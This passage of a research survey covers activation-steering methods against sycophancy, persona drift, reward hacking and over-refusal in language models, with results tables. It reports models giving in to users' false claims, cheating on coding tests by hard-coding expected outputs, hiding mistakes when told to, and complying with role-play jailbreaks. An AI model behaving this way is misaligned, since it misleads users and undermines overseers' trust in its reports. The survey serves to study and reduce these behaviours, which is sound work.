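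v′ = v_yield − (component of v_yield along v_update)

and the same with the two directions swapped. Ma and colleagues tried 36 steering settings on TruthfulQA. They counted a setting as selective if the model yielded no more often and accepted more evidence, whether the evidence came as a note or as the user's own claim. Removing the shared part raised the number of selective settings from 5 to 10. The gains were small. On a test set of 120 questions, Llama's best setting amounted to about five fewer cases of yielding and three more accepted corrections.

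Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, measured whether steering against sycophancy also makes a model agree less with correct statements. The steering vector was Llama 3 8B's mean activation before it disagreed with a user minus its mean activation before it agreed. For each of 25 topics, Buchan gave the model two opposing opinions in separate conversations. On seven topics, such as whether cats are better than dogs, the model usually agreed with both. Steering cut agreement on these topics by 89 percent. It also cut agreement with correct statements, such as that the Earth is round, by 14 percent in one comparison and 20 percent in another.

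A test that used only false claims would not have shown this. The unsteered model almost never agreed that the Earth is flat, so steering could not lower its rate of agreement much further, and the vector would have appeared not to affect factual answers.

Shapira and colleagues found greater damage on questions where the user had expressed no opinion. They built a vector from the difference between prompts with and without a wrong suggestion, and added it at the end of the prompt. They also tried pruning, which permanently set 1,000 of the model's weights to zero. The table gives percentages for Llama 3.1 8B.

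| Test | No edit | Steering | Pruning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives in to a wrong suggestion or unexplained doubt | 57.4 | 55.0 | 37.5 |
| Gives in when the user wants a particular answer | 57.7 | 40.5 | 38.7 |
| Gives in to a challenge after answering | 84.7 | 83.2 | 48.6 |
| MMLU accuracy | 57.0 | 45.0 | 57.7 |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 62.4 | 21.6 | 61.6 |

Steering substantially lowered sycophancy in only one of the three tests, and it reduced Llama's correct TriviaQA answers by about two thirds. A plain question contains no user suggestion, so an edit meant to cancel one may push the activation to values the model has rarely produced. The same method had little effect on Qwen2.5 7B, good or bad.

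Pruning looks much better in the table, but it also made the models less responsive to good information. Shapira and colleagues measured how far a claim moved the model's log-odds, the logarithm of the odds it gave the claimed answer. In Llama, pruning cut the effect of a user's wrong claim by 35 percent and the effect of a reliable source's correct one by 53 percent. The balance was better in Qwen, where the reductions were 42 and 25 percent, respectively.

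The same link appears in unedited models. Claude Opus 5 looks far less sycophantic than Claude Sonnet 5 because it adopted 21 percent of users' suggestions, while Sonnet adopted 78 percent. But Opus also adopted only 27 percent of suggestions from a source described as reliable, while Sonnet adopted 98 percent. Half of these suggestions were correct.

### Steering toward a skeptical persona

Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026), in *Playing Devil's Advocate*, treat resistance to the user as part of a persona. They took vectors for general roles, such as a skeptic or a judge, from a public library. Each vector is the model's mean activation while it plays the role minus its mean activation as the default assistant, and none was built with sycophancy in mind. For comparison, they made an ordinary CAA vector from about 2,000 pairs of sycophantic and honest answers. They added each vector at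 one middle layer, on every token.

The test used 300 philosophy questions. In each, the user states an opinion and the model chooses between two answers, one of which matches that opinion. The first number in each cell is the percentage-point change in the share of sycophantic choices, and the second is the change in the log-odds of the sycophantic answer over the other one.

| Vector | Gemma 2 27B | Qwen 3 32B |
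|---|---|---|
| CAA | −8.9 / −0.88 | −20.9 / −1.97 |
| Skeptic | −9.6 / −0.71 | −18.1 / −1.82 |
| Devil's Advocate | −8.7 / −0.52 | −16.6 / −2.27 |
| Judge | −9.3 / −0.56 | −4.4 / −1.70 |
| Random, average of ten | +3.0 / −0.15 | −1.6 / −0.76 |

Before steering, Gemma made the sycophantic choice 59.7 percent of the time and Qwen 84 percent. Kelkar and colleagues report that the three roles achieved 68 percent of CAA's effect on the log-odds in Gemma and 98 percent in Qwen. For the models' choices, the figures were about 103 percent in Gemma and 62 percent in Qwen. Qwen's Judge vector shifted the log-odds considerably but changed few answers.

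Some of Qwen's shift may also be unrelated to personas. Random vectors of the same strength lowered its log-odds by 0.76 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.91, so the effects of the three roles were only 1.0 to 1.7 standard deviations beyond the random average. In Gemma, they were 2.5 to 3.8 standard deviations beyond it.

A role's name does not reliably predict how its vector affects sycophancy. Vectors for agreeable roles such as Peacekeeper did not consistently increase sycophancy. Steering toward the Scientist and Contrarian roles reduced it in Gemma, while steering away from them reduced it in Qwen.

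To check for over-correction, Kelkar and colleagues gave Qwen eight true and eight false factual claims. Their first scoring method, which looked for keywords, counted 9 correct responses for CAA, 12 for the unsteered model and 14 for Judge. It scored several answers wrongly, including one in which the CAA-steered model agreed that 2 + 2 = 4. An AI reviewer regraded the responses and found the right fact in all 16 for CAA, Skeptic, Judge and the unsteered model, and in 13 for Devil's Advocate, whose other three were unclear. Sixteen easy claims are enough to rule out a model that contradicts everything, but they might miss a loss like Buchan's 14 to 20 percent, which would amount to only one or two of the eight true claims.

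Most of the philosophy questions have no agreed answer, so a model that disagrees with the user more often is not necessarily giving better answers.

### Scaling activations instead of adding a vector

Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *PCA-guided Activation Scaling for Monotonic Bidirectional Control over LLM Sycophancy*, wanted an intervention that steadily reduces sycophancy as its strength increases. Adding a vector often fails to do this. With CAA, for example, Gemma 2 9B became more honest at moderate strength, became less honest at higher strength, and partly recovered at the highest.

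The PAS method starts from 200 pairs of multiple-choice prompts. Both prompts in a pair have the same question, the same stated user opinion and the same final words, "Answer: (A)". Option A is the user's wrong answer in one prompt and, in the other, the answer the model gives when no opinion is stated. Because the final words match, the difference in activations reflects the option's content rather than its letter.

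PAS subtracts the average difference μ from these differences and uses principal component analysis to find the 100 or 150 directions along which they vary most. At run time it splits each activation, less μ, into a part p inside that set of directions and a remainder r:

h′ = μ + β²p + βr

With β = 1, the activation doesn't change. Suppose μ is zero and the only selected direction is the third coordinate. With β = 1.5, the activation (2, 2, 1) becomes (3, 3, 2.25), and with β = 0.5 it becomes (1, 1, 0.25). PAS is always on because it applies this change to every token at one layer.

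The formula enlarges whatever component an activation already has, positive or negative, so it does not inherently push toward honesty. Chen and colleagues found experimentally that values above 1 make the models more honest, but they do not claim to know why.

The next table averages results over three models and three datasets. Each change is the largest the method reached at any strength, in percentage points. The last column is the rank correlation between strength and honesty, which is 1 if every increase in strength raises honesty.

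| Method | Rise in honest answers | Fall in sycophantic answers | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Angular steering (rotates activations) | 2.2 | 2.0 | −0.29 |
| Conceptor steering (applies a fixed matrix) | 4.0 | 9.6 | −0.23 |
| CAA | 8.2 | 13.2 | −0.12 |
| Examples in the prompt | 11.7 | 13.4 | +0.46 |
| PAS | 13.5 | 15.4 | +0.92 |

The effect of PAS changes with steering strength far more consistently than the effects of the other methods. It is less certain that PAS has a larger effect, since it beat putting a few examples in the prompt by only about 2 points. The unsteered Qwen model scored 62.9 percent for honesty on math problems in one baseline run and 58.1 percent in another, so differences of a few points can arise without any steering.

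The effect also carried over to written answers. On stories in which the narrator is at fault but claims innocence, Qwen's share of honest judgments rose from 57.9 to 87.0 percent, though each setting had only 30 examples.

Chen and colleagues warn that a large β could make a model reject valid opinions. They score a model on whether it keeps its own answer or adopts the user's competing one, so a model that ignored users' opinions altogether would score well.

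### Filtering memories while steering

Some assistants store what users told them in earlier conversations, and a stored belief can bias a later answer even if the user doesn't mention it again. *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs* (Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues, 2026) combines constant steering with a gate on these memories. The gate is an external language model that reads the question and labels each memory as a belief, a preference or a fact about the user. A fixed table then determines whether to keep the memory, drop it or rewrite it with a note, for example that it records a belief and not an established fact. The gate changes the prompt but doesn't control the steering.

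With the gate in place and no steering, Llama 3.1 8B gave sycophantic answers 35.80 percent of the time, averaged over three AI judges. Mild steering away from sycophancy lowered the rate to 31.32 percent, while accuracy fell from 43.99 to 43.31 percent. The fall in sycophancy was not statistically significant under any judge, with p-values from 0.08 to 0.63 on 149 paired items. Sharma and colleagues compared steering against sycophancy with no steering 600 times, across models, gates and judges. After they corrected for the number of tests, no comparison showed a significant reduction in sycophancy and two showed significant increases.

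The evidence for the memory gate was stronger. Without steering, the gate significantly lowered sycophancy on factual questions in 11 of 12 model-judge combinations. Dropping every memory reduced overall sycophancy further but cut Llama's accuracy to 13.51 percent, because many questions needed the memories. The selective rule therefore worked better than the constant one here, though it selected text rather than activation edits.

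Sharma and colleagues did not test agreement with true statements or compare their vector with random ones, so even the small reduction in sycophancy they saw could come from a general push toward disagreement.

### What a sycophancy gate would have to recognize

A model's activations seem to contain information that a gate could use. In Buchan's experiment, the activations before sycophantic agreement and before agreement with facts varied along largely different directions. The steering vector overlapped equally with both sets of directions, so the edit could not use this difference, but a separate detector might.

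Such a detector also has to work on forms of pressure it wasn't trained on. Shapira and colleagues trained a probe on answers to simple wrong suggestions and then kept its threshold fixed. On new questions with the same wording, it classified more than 99 percent of answers correctly. Accuracy fell to 51 percent, which is chance level, when the user challenged an answer the model had already given, and to 52 percent when the user argued for the wrong answer. The AUROC in these two cases was still 0.79 and 0.75, so the probe kept much of its ability to rank answers, but the fixed threshold no longer worked.

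### How the medical system builds its edits and gates

Tripathi, Neupane and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Activation Steering for Reducing Sycophancy & Hallucination in Medical Question Answering*, built a gated system for answering questions about patient records. They used two open models from Google: MedGemma 1.5 4B, which specializes in medicine, and the general-purpose Gemma 3 12B. The system has one edit to reduce unsupported claims and another to reduce giving in to pressure, each with its own gate.

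The examples are pairs of conversations with the same record and question but opposite endings. In one pair, the record lists an allergy to Percocet, and the user asks whether the record supports an allergy to naproxen. The grounded ending says it does not, while the other agrees that the patient is allergic to naproxen. Tripathi and colleagues wrote 200 pairs for each behavior and 200 for the two combined, and trained on 140 pairs from each set.

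Tripathi and colleagues ranked attention heads by the accuracy of their probes, as in ITI, which gave 48 candidates for hallucination and 24 for sycophancy. They then tested the candidates by removing them, and kept only those whose removal reduced the unwanted behavior. This second step helps exclude heads that predict a behavior without influencing it. In MedGemma, four hallucination heads remained, in layers 24, 26, 28 and 30.

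For each surviving head, the steering direction v is the mean output over grounded endings minus the mean over the opposite endings, scaled to length 1. While the model writes, the system changes the head's output h to

h′ = h + α·s·ρ(t)·σ·v

Here α is the steering strength, and σ is how much the head's output normally varies. The value s comes from a soft gate. The factor ρ(t) shrinks after the first few tokens, so the edit shapes the opening of the answer and then fades. ITI's constant edit has neither s nor ρ(t).

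Two small detectors, one for false claims and one for pressure, set the gate values from the user's latest message. Each gate controls only its own edit, and its value stays the same for the whole answer.

Tripathi and colleagues chose α by testing a range of strengths on 20 validation pairs. They kept the smallest strength that changed the behavior while keeping the text fluent and the answers to 20 general medical questions close to the reference answers.

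### One patient record, turn by turn

A fictional patient, Jane Doe, is on the hospital's Medicine service with abdominal pain. The user first asks which service the record lists. This message contains no false claim and no pressure, so both gates are at 0 and the unedited model answers "Medicine".

Next, the user says that the service is Endocrinology and the model's answer is wrong. The false-claim gate rises to 0.78 and the pressure gate stays at 0. In an example calibration, α is 6 for both edits, so at full effect the hallucination heads move by 6 × 0.78, or about 4.7 times their normal variation. The model replies that the record does not support the claim and repeats that the service is Medicine.

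In the pressure example, the user again says Endocrinology and tells the model to change its answer and agree. The false-claim gate stays at 0, while the pressure gate opens to 0.82 and moves the sycophancy heads by about 4.9 times their normal variation. The model gives the recorded service instead of agreeing. In a fourth message, the user claims to have checked the record and also demands agreement, which opens the false-claim gate to 0.91 and the pressure gate to 0.88.

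A real detector would probably produce less clear-cut readings than these. The false-claim message also challenges the model, and the pressure message repeats the false claim, yet in each case one gate stays fully closed.

### Results on ordinary questions and under pressure

Tripathi and colleagues tested the system on 200 reconstructed hospital discharge summaries that they had not used to build it. For each summary, they ran three conversations, one aimed at sycophancy, one at hallucination and one at both, which gave 600 per model. Every conversation started with a neutral question, and then the user applied four levels of pressure: contradicting the answer, claiming to have checked the record, claiming to have checked it several times, and finally saying that a doctor named in the record had confirmed the false version. An AI judge decided when the model gave in.

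| | MedGemma 1.5 4B | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| False-claim gate, AUROC | 0.744 | 0.807 |
| Pressure gate, AUROC | 0.942 | 0.841 |
| Conversations in which steering held longer | 551 | 487 |
| Conversations in which steering gave in earlier | 12 | 48 |
| No difference | 37 | 65 |
| Running time compared with the unsteered model | 1.85× | 1.03× |

Without steering, MedGemma gave in during 570 of the 600 conversations, so the system helped in nearly all the cases where it could. A model that gives in at the fourth level of pressure instead of the first still counts as having "held longer". But in a smaller test with five levels of pressure on ten records, the steered MedGemma kept the recorded answer in every case but one, while the unsteered model always gave in at the highest level.

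Without steering, other models varied widely on the same ten records. Google's Gemma 4 31B always gave in at the highest level of pressure meant to induce sycophancy, while OpenAI's o4-mini and Claude Sonnet 5 kept the recorded answer every time. But Sonnet 5 adopted 78 percent of users' suggestions in Shapira and colleagues' multiple-choice test, where it had no record to check. Results from the medical system may therefore not carry over to questions whose answers the model has not been given.

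On ordinary questions, the false-claim gate opened about 4 percent of the time and the pressure gate about 2 percent. Steered and unsteered answers were almost identical in meaning (a similarity of 0.997 out of 1 for both models), largely because the gates rarely opened.

Tripathi and colleagues don't report how often each gate missed a false claim or a pressure message, but the AUROC limits how many it could catch. If the negative cases used to compute MedGemma's AUROC of 0.744 resembled the ordinary questions, a gate that fires on 4 percent of those questions could catch at most 78 percent of false claims.

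With steering, Gemma gave in earlier four times as often as MedGemma did. Its two edits also interfered with each other more. Tripathi and colleagues tested this by switching on one edit at a time and checking its effect on the other behavior. MedGemma scored 79 out of 100 for separation, and Gemma scored 50. They could partly tell the conversations that steering harmed from those it helped by comparing the model's activations with patterns for related behaviors, such as overclaiming and conceding. The AUROC was about 0.71 in both models, which is probably too low for a second gate that blocks harmful edits.

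The intervention increased MedGemma's running time by 85 percent, compared with the 2 to 6 percent that Ferrando and colleagues measured for DSAS. Tripathi and colleagues attribute MedGemma's increase to detecting and editing during generation, and say it is more noticeable in longer conversations and under stronger pressure.

### When the user is right

In all 600 conversations, the user is wrong and the record is right, so a model that always follows the record would get a perfect score on this test. Real records contain mistakes, and a clinician who says that a colleague has confirmed a change may be telling the truth.

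Tripathi and colleagues therefore ran a separate test of 100 legitimate corrections. They inserted a wrong answer into the conversation as if the model had given it, for example that Jane Doe's service was Endocrinology. The user then told the model its answer was wrong and asked it to check the record again, without giving the right answer.

The gates opened on these messages too. The false-claim and pressure gates averaged 0.51 and 0.50 in Gemma, and 0.99 and 0.50 in MedGemma. MedGemma's false-claim gate was almost fully open even though the user had made no false claim, so it seems to respond to the user disputing an answer, whether or not the dispute is justified.

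The models still accepted most corrections. Gemma never explicitly rejected information that the record supported, and MedGemma did so twice. This is probably partly because the edit's direction comes from endings that follow the record. It therefore pushes the model toward the record more than toward its own previous answer, and in this test the record agreed with the user. Buchan's vector came from disagreement itself, so it had no such push toward the record.

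With 100 cases, zero failures are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 3 percent, and two failures with a rate of up to about 7 percent. There is also no figure for the unsteered models, so MedGemma's two failures might have happened without the edit. A harder test would have the user supply something new and true, such as a lab result that arrived after the record was written, because the edit would then push the model to reject the correction.

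### The comparison without a gate

Tripathi and colleagues use gates because, they say, always-on steering can damage answers that were already correct. But they compared the gated system only with the unsteered model, and did not test the same heads, directions and strengths with the gates fixed at 1. Their results therefore show that the whole system works under pressure, but not how much the gates contribute.

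How much the gates matter depends on whether the edit disturbs answers to ordinary questions. It might not disturb answers about the record, since it pushes toward the record and fades after a few tokens. Constant steering would then protect the model just as well, with no detectors to train and no cases for them to miss. If the edit does disturb ordinary answers, the gates prevent nearly all of that damage by staying closed.

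MedGemma's published false-claim gate values averaged 0.99 on valid corrections, so its hallucination edit ran at almost the same strength as it would without a gate. Even if the gate weakens the edit on ordinary questions, it gives almost no protection to a user correcting a real mistake.

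## Capping activations so the edit acts only past a threshold

*The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) introduced activation capping to keep models in their usual role as helpful assistants. The method edits activations only when they pass a limit along one direction, so it has no separate detector, whereas the medical system needs trained detectors for pressure and false claims.

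### The Assistant Axis

A language model learns from its training text to write as many different characters, and later training makes one of them, the assistant, its default. To find a direction for this default, Lu and colleagues used a list of 275 roles, ranging from consultant and editor to ghost and bard. Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B answered 240 questions in each role, under five different instructions, and then answered the same questions as themselves. Lu and colleagues discarded answers that did not play the role, averaged the activations for each role, and computed

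v = (mean activation as the default assistant) − (mean of the role averages)

The direction v, called the Assistant Axis, is an ordinary mean difference. A second direction, computed without the assistant's activations, is the one along which the roles differ most from one another. In all three models it was similar to v, with a cosine similarity above 0.71 at the middle layer. Evaluators and consultants were at one end of it, and ghosts and bards were at the other.

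Pushing a model's activations away from the assistant end makes it more likely to take on another identity. When Lu and colleagues told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they pushed its activations, it answered that it was Alex Carter, a developer with over a decade of experience.

Models also move along the axis without steering. Lu and colleagues ran 100 conversations on each of four subjects, with another language model playing the user for up to 15 turns. All three models drifted away from the assistant end of the axis in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about AI. They mostly stayed close to it when helping with code or writing, although Gemma drifted somewhat on writing tasks.

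Models may be less stable in longer coding sessions. *ContextEcho* (2026) tested 23 frontier models from 10 organizations in long agentic coding sessions and found that some drifted substantially. The drift mainly affected the models' identity and tone, while their answers to factual questions hardly changed.

The content of the user's latest message explained 53 to 77 percent of the variation in where the model's next answer fell on the axis. Emotional disclosures and demands that the model reflect on its own nature lowered the answer's projection onto the axis, while practical questions raised it. A correction for drift therefore has to respond during the conversation, because checking only the opening message would miss most of the drift.

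### How the capping rule works

The rule is

h′ = h − v·min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here v is the Assistant Axis scaled to length 1, ⟨h, v⟩ is the projection (how far the activation h extends along v), and τ is the cap. Suppose τ is 5. If the projection is 3, the minimum of −2 and 0 is −2, so the rule adds 2v and raises the projection to 5. If the projection is 7, the minimum of 2 and 0 is 0, so the activation doesn't change.

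With v = (0.6, 0, 0.8), the activation (1, 2, 3) has a projection of 3 and becomes (2.2, 2, 4.6). The activation (5, 2, 5) has a projection of 7 and stays as it is. The "cap" is a lower limit on the projection, so it limits how far the model can move away from the assistant.

The rule runs on every token at every layer where an engineer installs it, but changes only the activations below the cap. MERA's formula has the same form, with a predicted error in place of the projection. Here the distance below the cap sets the size of the edit, whereas DSAS needs a separate probe to set it. An activation just below the cap barely changes, so an unneeded edit near the threshold does little harm.

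The disadvantage of capping is that it has to use the same direction to detect when to act and to make the edit, but Sadeghi and Becker found that different directions work better for the two jobs.

### Setting the cap and testing it

To set τ, Lu and colleagues measured projections in 912,000 samples of the models answering questions as the assistant or in a role. They tried caps at the 1st, 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles and at several ranges of layers. Capping a single layer had too little effect. Capping at the 25th percentile gave the best balance between safety and capability when applied at layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen and 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama.

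The safety test used 1,100 jailbreaks that tell the model to play a character, such as a hacker or an extremist, who is likely to comply with a harmful request. Without an edit, the three models gave harmful answers 65.3 to 88.5 percent of the time. The rate was 0.5 to 4.5 percent when they received the same questions without the character.

Four other tests measured capability: IFEval for following instructions, MMLU Pro for knowledge, GSM8K for math, and EQ-Bench for emotional intelligence. Lu and colleagues included EQ-Bench because they suspected that capping might weaken a model's social skills.

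Capping reduced harmful answers by nearly 60 percent in Qwen and Llama with no measured loss of capability. Anthropic, which supported the research, puts the reduction at roughly 50 percent in its summary. With starting rates like those above, a 60 percent reduction would leave 26 to 35 percent of the jailbreaks successful. Lu and colleagues chose the cap and layers using the same tests they report results on, so the method may do slightly worse on new prompts.

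They replayed several longer conversations with the cap in place. In one, a simulated user came to believe that Qwen was becoming conscious and mentioned that relatives were worried. The unedited model told the user, "You are a pioneer of the new kind of mind." The capped model discussed AI consciousness more cautiously and did not encourage the delusion. In another conversation, the unedited Llama endorsed a user's wish to leave the world behind, while the capped model recognized signs of serious distress. These individual examples don't show how often capping would help.

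### How often the cap acts on ordinary text

Lu and colleagues report that the 25th-percentile cap is close to the mean projection of the assistant's own answers. If those projections are spread evenly around their mean, about half are below the cap, and capping would change them even in an ordinary conversation. Anthropic, however, describes capping as a light-touch intervention that leaves most behavior untouched.

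The edit probably acts more often than the 25th percentile suggests. Nearly all of the 912,000 samples came from prompts that assigned a role, and the axis points from the average role toward the assistant, so the assistant's mean should be well above the 25th percentile. The two descriptions of the threshold are easiest to reconcile if Lu and colleagues counted percentiles from the assistant's end, in which case the cap would change about three quarters of the samples.

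Frequent edits can still be small. If ordinary projections follow a bell curve, a cap at the mean changes half of them and raises their average by 0.4 standard deviations. Lowering the cap by one standard deviation reduces these figures to 16 percent and 0.08 standard deviations. The capability results are consistent with frequent, small edits, because they show only that the edits did little damage on those tests, not that edits were rare.

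Capping may degrade responses more for people who want the model to sound unlike an assistant. Requests for a particular author's voice were among the messages that lowered the projection, and none of the four capability tests measures fiction or role-play. A novelist who asks for a ghost's monologue could get a blander one. Capping does not prevent all role-play, however. In one replayed conversation, the capped Qwen still played a broker of insider information, but it refused the user's unethical requests or suggested legal alternatives.

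### One-sided edits compared with a constant push

Anthropic says the researchers developed capping because constantly steering a model toward the assistant risks hurting its capabilities. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) directly compares the two kinds of edit by steering Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6-27B toward honesty.

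In their main test, the system prompt (the developer's instructions to the model) says that the model made a specific mistake, such as missing a security flaw in a code review. It then tells the model to hide the mistake from the user who asks about it. Herbster and colleagues trained a classifier to tell activations in honest answers from those in dishonest ones. The classifier supplied both a direction v of length 1 and a boundary m. If p is an activation's projection along v, the two one-sided edits are

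- target edit: if p < m, move the projection to a fixed target s
- mirror edit: if p < m, add 2α(m − p) to the projection

With α = 1, the mirror edit reflects the activation to the same distance on the other side of the boundary. Neither edit changes activations above the boundary. The next table compares both edits with capping and a constant push, using a boundary of 5, a target of 15 and α = 4.

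| Projection before | Cap | Target edit | Mirror edit | Constant push of 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 15 | 19 | 7 |
| 4.9 | 5 | 15 | 5.7 | 8.9 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 11 |

A cap moves an activation only as far as the boundary. The other two one-sided edits are also selective about which activations they change, but they can move them far past it. For honesty, Herbster and colleagues used a mirror edit with α = 4 and a target 36 standard deviations above the mean for honest answers.

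The table below gives the results for Llama. An AI judge scored honesty from 0 to 100 on 112 test scenarios. Herbster and colleagues also steered toward compassion, using prompts that told the model to be dismissive of people in distress. The MMLU columns give percent accuracy under each kind of steering.

| Edit | Honesty | MMLU, honesty steering | Compassion | MMLU, compassion steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
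| None | 24 | 82.2 | 25 | 82.2 |
| Constant push | 75 | about 69 | 78 | about 75 |
| Target edit | 77 | 65.8 | 75 | 78.3 |
| Mirror edit | 62 | 78.9 | 71 | 82.1 |

The unedited model scored 93 when prompted for honesty and 81 when prompted for compassion. No edit fully restored honesty, but the constant push came close to restoring compassion.

Even though the target edit has a threshold, it lowered MMLU scores more than the constant push did when steering for honesty. Herbster and colleagues found that Llama's activations on ordinary text often fall below or close to the honesty boundary, so the edit moved many harmless activations all the way to its distant target. The classifier was trained to separate honest from dishonest answers, and that training doesn't determine where an unrelated exam question will fall. DSAS avoids this problem by including ordinary text in the gate's training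 examples.

The mirror edit did much less damage because it changes activations near the boundary only slightly. Some of its advantage may also come from steering less, since it restored 13 points less honesty than the constant push. Herbster and colleagues chose each method's strength to maximize honesty while keeping the text coherent, so they did not compare the methods at equal effect.

A third test, on abusive language, gives clearer evidence for one-sided edits. Across all the strengths Herbster and colleagues tried, Llama with the mirror edit won 49 to 53 percent of AlpacaEval comparisons against the unedited model. With the constant push, it won 37 percent at the lowest strength and 6 percent at the strength used to reduce abuse. Even at the lowest strength tested, the constant push therefore did more harm than the mirror edit did at any strength.

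The results were different in Qwen. The constant push raised honesty from 31 to 80, while the target edit raised it to 66 and the mirror edit to 54. The target edit lowered MMLU accuracy by less than a point when steering for honesty, so its large loss in Llama came from where that model's boundary fell. On MASK, a separate test of whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure, all three edits raised Qwen's honesty score from 63 percent to between 76 and 79 percent.

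Much of the effect came from editing the prompt as well as the answer. When Herbster and colleagues edited only the answer, Llama's honesty score reached just 38 to 42 under all three methods. Editing the prompt probably weakens the instruction to lie before the model starts writing. A one-sided edit that starts only when an answer goes wrong would lose that benefit.

Constant steering also made answers more repetitive in long conversations. Over ten turns of compassion steering, it raised the share of repeated four-word sequences within an answer from about 4 to 18 percent, while the share stayed stable with the mirror edit. None of the methods measurably slowed the model.

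### Capping to prevent cheating on code

A threshold does not always improve an edit. In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Realistic Scenarios Through Representation Engineering*, Meek, Cox and colleagues (2026) applied capping to reward hacking, in which a model earns a good score without doing the task. They gave Qwen3.5-27B programming problems with deliberately faulty tests that it could pass only by cheating, for example by writing the expected outputs directly into its code.

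Activations spiked along the cheating direction shortly before the model cheated. A cap suits this pattern because it can remove the spikes without changing the rest of the reasoning. Here the cap was an upper limit, since a higher projection meant more cheating.

The unedited model cheated on 27 percent of the faulty problems and solved 75 percent of the normal ones. Capping lowered cheating to 3 percent or less without significantly changing the share of normal problems solved. But Meek and colleagues got the best result by adding a constant vector they had optimized to make honest statements more likely and cheating less likely. With that vector, the model never cheated on the test problems and solved 82 percent of the normal ones.

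Meek and colleagues tested only one model on these problems, but their result shows that a well-trained vector can be added to every reasoning token without hurting task performance. Simply telling the model not to cheat also worked well, lowering its cheating rate to 2 percent.

The thresholds did not carry over to other tasks. The activations had a different distribution when Meek and colleagues moved from code to ordinary written questions, and the researchers used 91 of their 400 examples to choose new settings. A cap set on one kind of text may act too often or too rarely on another.

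### Harmful behavior with a normal projection

Capping can't correct harmful behavior that leaves the projection in its normal range. The Assistant Axis measures how much a model resembles its default character, which is related to harm but not the same thing.

Lu and colleagues gave Qwen, Llama and Gemma a role in one turn and a harmful question in the next. The projection in the first turn correlated at only 0.39 to 0.52 with the rate of harmful answers in the second. The angel and demon roles were about equally far from the assistant, but the demon roles produced more harmful answers. A cap can therefore restrain a harmless angel role as much as a demon role.

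Answers close to the assistant end of the Assistant Axis were very rarely harmful in this test, which is the main evidence that keeping a model there makes it safer. But the test covered only requests for obviously harmful help. A model can invent a citation or agree with a user's mistake in a calm, professional voice, and a cap on the axis would not take effect.

Restoring one direction can also leave related problems in place. Herbster and colleagues trained Llama on risky financial advice, which made 40.7 percent of its answers misaligned, even on unrelated subjects. The target edit raised its MASK honesty score from 46 to 79 percent, higher than before the harmful training. But 24.2 percent of its answers were still misaligned after the target edit, and 20.8 percent after the mirror edit.

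## How always-on steering changes behavior it was not meant to touch

A model over-refuses when it turns down harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. Steering the model toward compliance reduces over-refusal but may also make it comply with requests it should refuse.

Goyal and Daumé measured this risk in *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?* (February 2026). They call an edit specific if it changes only the behavior it targets, and they test for this in three ways. The first test checks general ability, using fluency and performance on MMLU and GSM8K. The second checks closely related behavior, in this case whether the model still refuses plainly harmful requests. The third checks the same refusals under changed conditions, with a jailbreak prompt in front of each harmful request. Of the 12 earlier steering methods and benchmarks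 they reviewed, eight included a check of general ability, two included at least a partial check of closely related behavior, and none included the third test.

### Five edits against over-refusal

Four of the five edits add a vector at a single layer and token position. They differ in where the vector comes from:

- The mean-difference vector is the average activation for good examples minus the average for bad ones.
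- The probe vector is the list of weights in a linear classifier that tells the two groups apart.
- The supervised vector comes from training, which adjusts it until the good answers become more likely.
- ReFT-r1 trains a vector on the classifier's goal and the supervised goal together.

The good examples are helpful answers to harmless questions, including questions that sound harmful. The bad examples are refusals of questions that only sound harmful. Goyal and Daumé also included refusals of truly harmful requests in the good examples so that the vector wouldn't represent compliance in general.

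The fifth edit, partial orthogonalization, removes a direction instead of adding one. It starts from two mean differences:

w_true = (mean for harmful requests) − (mean for harmless requests)

w_false = (mean for requests that only sound harmful) − (mean for harmless requests)

It then subtracts the overlap:

w = w_false − λ·(component of w_false along w_true)

With λ = 1, w is at right angles to w_true. For example, if w_true is (0.6, 0, 0.8) and w_false is (2, 1, 1), the component of w_false along w_true is (1.2, 0, 1.6), and subtracting it from w_false gives w = (0.8, 1, −0.6). The method ablates w from the activation, which should stop the model from refusing harmless questions without affecting its refusal of harmful ones.

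### What the three tests found in Llama 3.1 8B

The table gives the unedited model's scores as percentages and each edit's effect in percentage points. PHTest and ORBench contain harmless questions that models tend to refuse, and only PHTest supplied training examples. Llama Guard 2, a model trained to recognize harmful text, classified answers to harmful requests as safe or unsafe.

| Edit | PHTest answered | ORBench answered | MMLU | GSM8K | Safe answers, plain harmful requests | Safe answers, with jailbreak |
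|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84 | 43 | 55 | 45 | 97 | 55 |
| Mean difference | +8 | +15 | −7 | +5 | −4 | −28 |
| Probe | +10 | +32 | 0 | +2 | −10 | −30 |
| Supervised | +4 | −21 | −8 | +3 | +1 | −19 |
| ReFT-r1 | +5 | +5 | +3 | +6 | −3 | −23 |
| Partial orthogonalization | +9 | +57 | −1 | +2 | −3 | −25 |

None of the changes in general ability was statistically significant, and refusal of plain harmful requests mostly held. A developer who ran only the first two tests would probably have approved partial orthogonalization, which got Llama to answer every ORBench question and lowered safety on plain harmful requests by 3 points. But it lowered safety by 25 points when a jailbreak prompt preceded the same requests. The third test paired 25 jailbreak prompts with 100 harmful requests, so the probe vector's 30-point drop in safety means 750 more unsafe answers out of 2,500.

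The second test was also easier to pass than the third. Goyal and Daumé chose each vector's strength and position to widen the gap between compliance with harmless questions and with plain harmful requests, so the tuning protected ordinary refusal but not refusal under jailbreaks.

Edits that made the model more willing to answer harmless questions generally reduced its safety more. But the supervised vector made Llama refuse more ORBench questions and still lowered its safety under jailbreaks by 19 points, so an edit can reduce safety without making the model more helpful.

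The three smaller models lost 5 to 18 points under jailbreaks. Leaving refusals of harmful requests out of the training examples made little overall difference. Without those refusals, Llama lost 27 to 32 points with the four added vectors.

### Why disguised requests lose their protection

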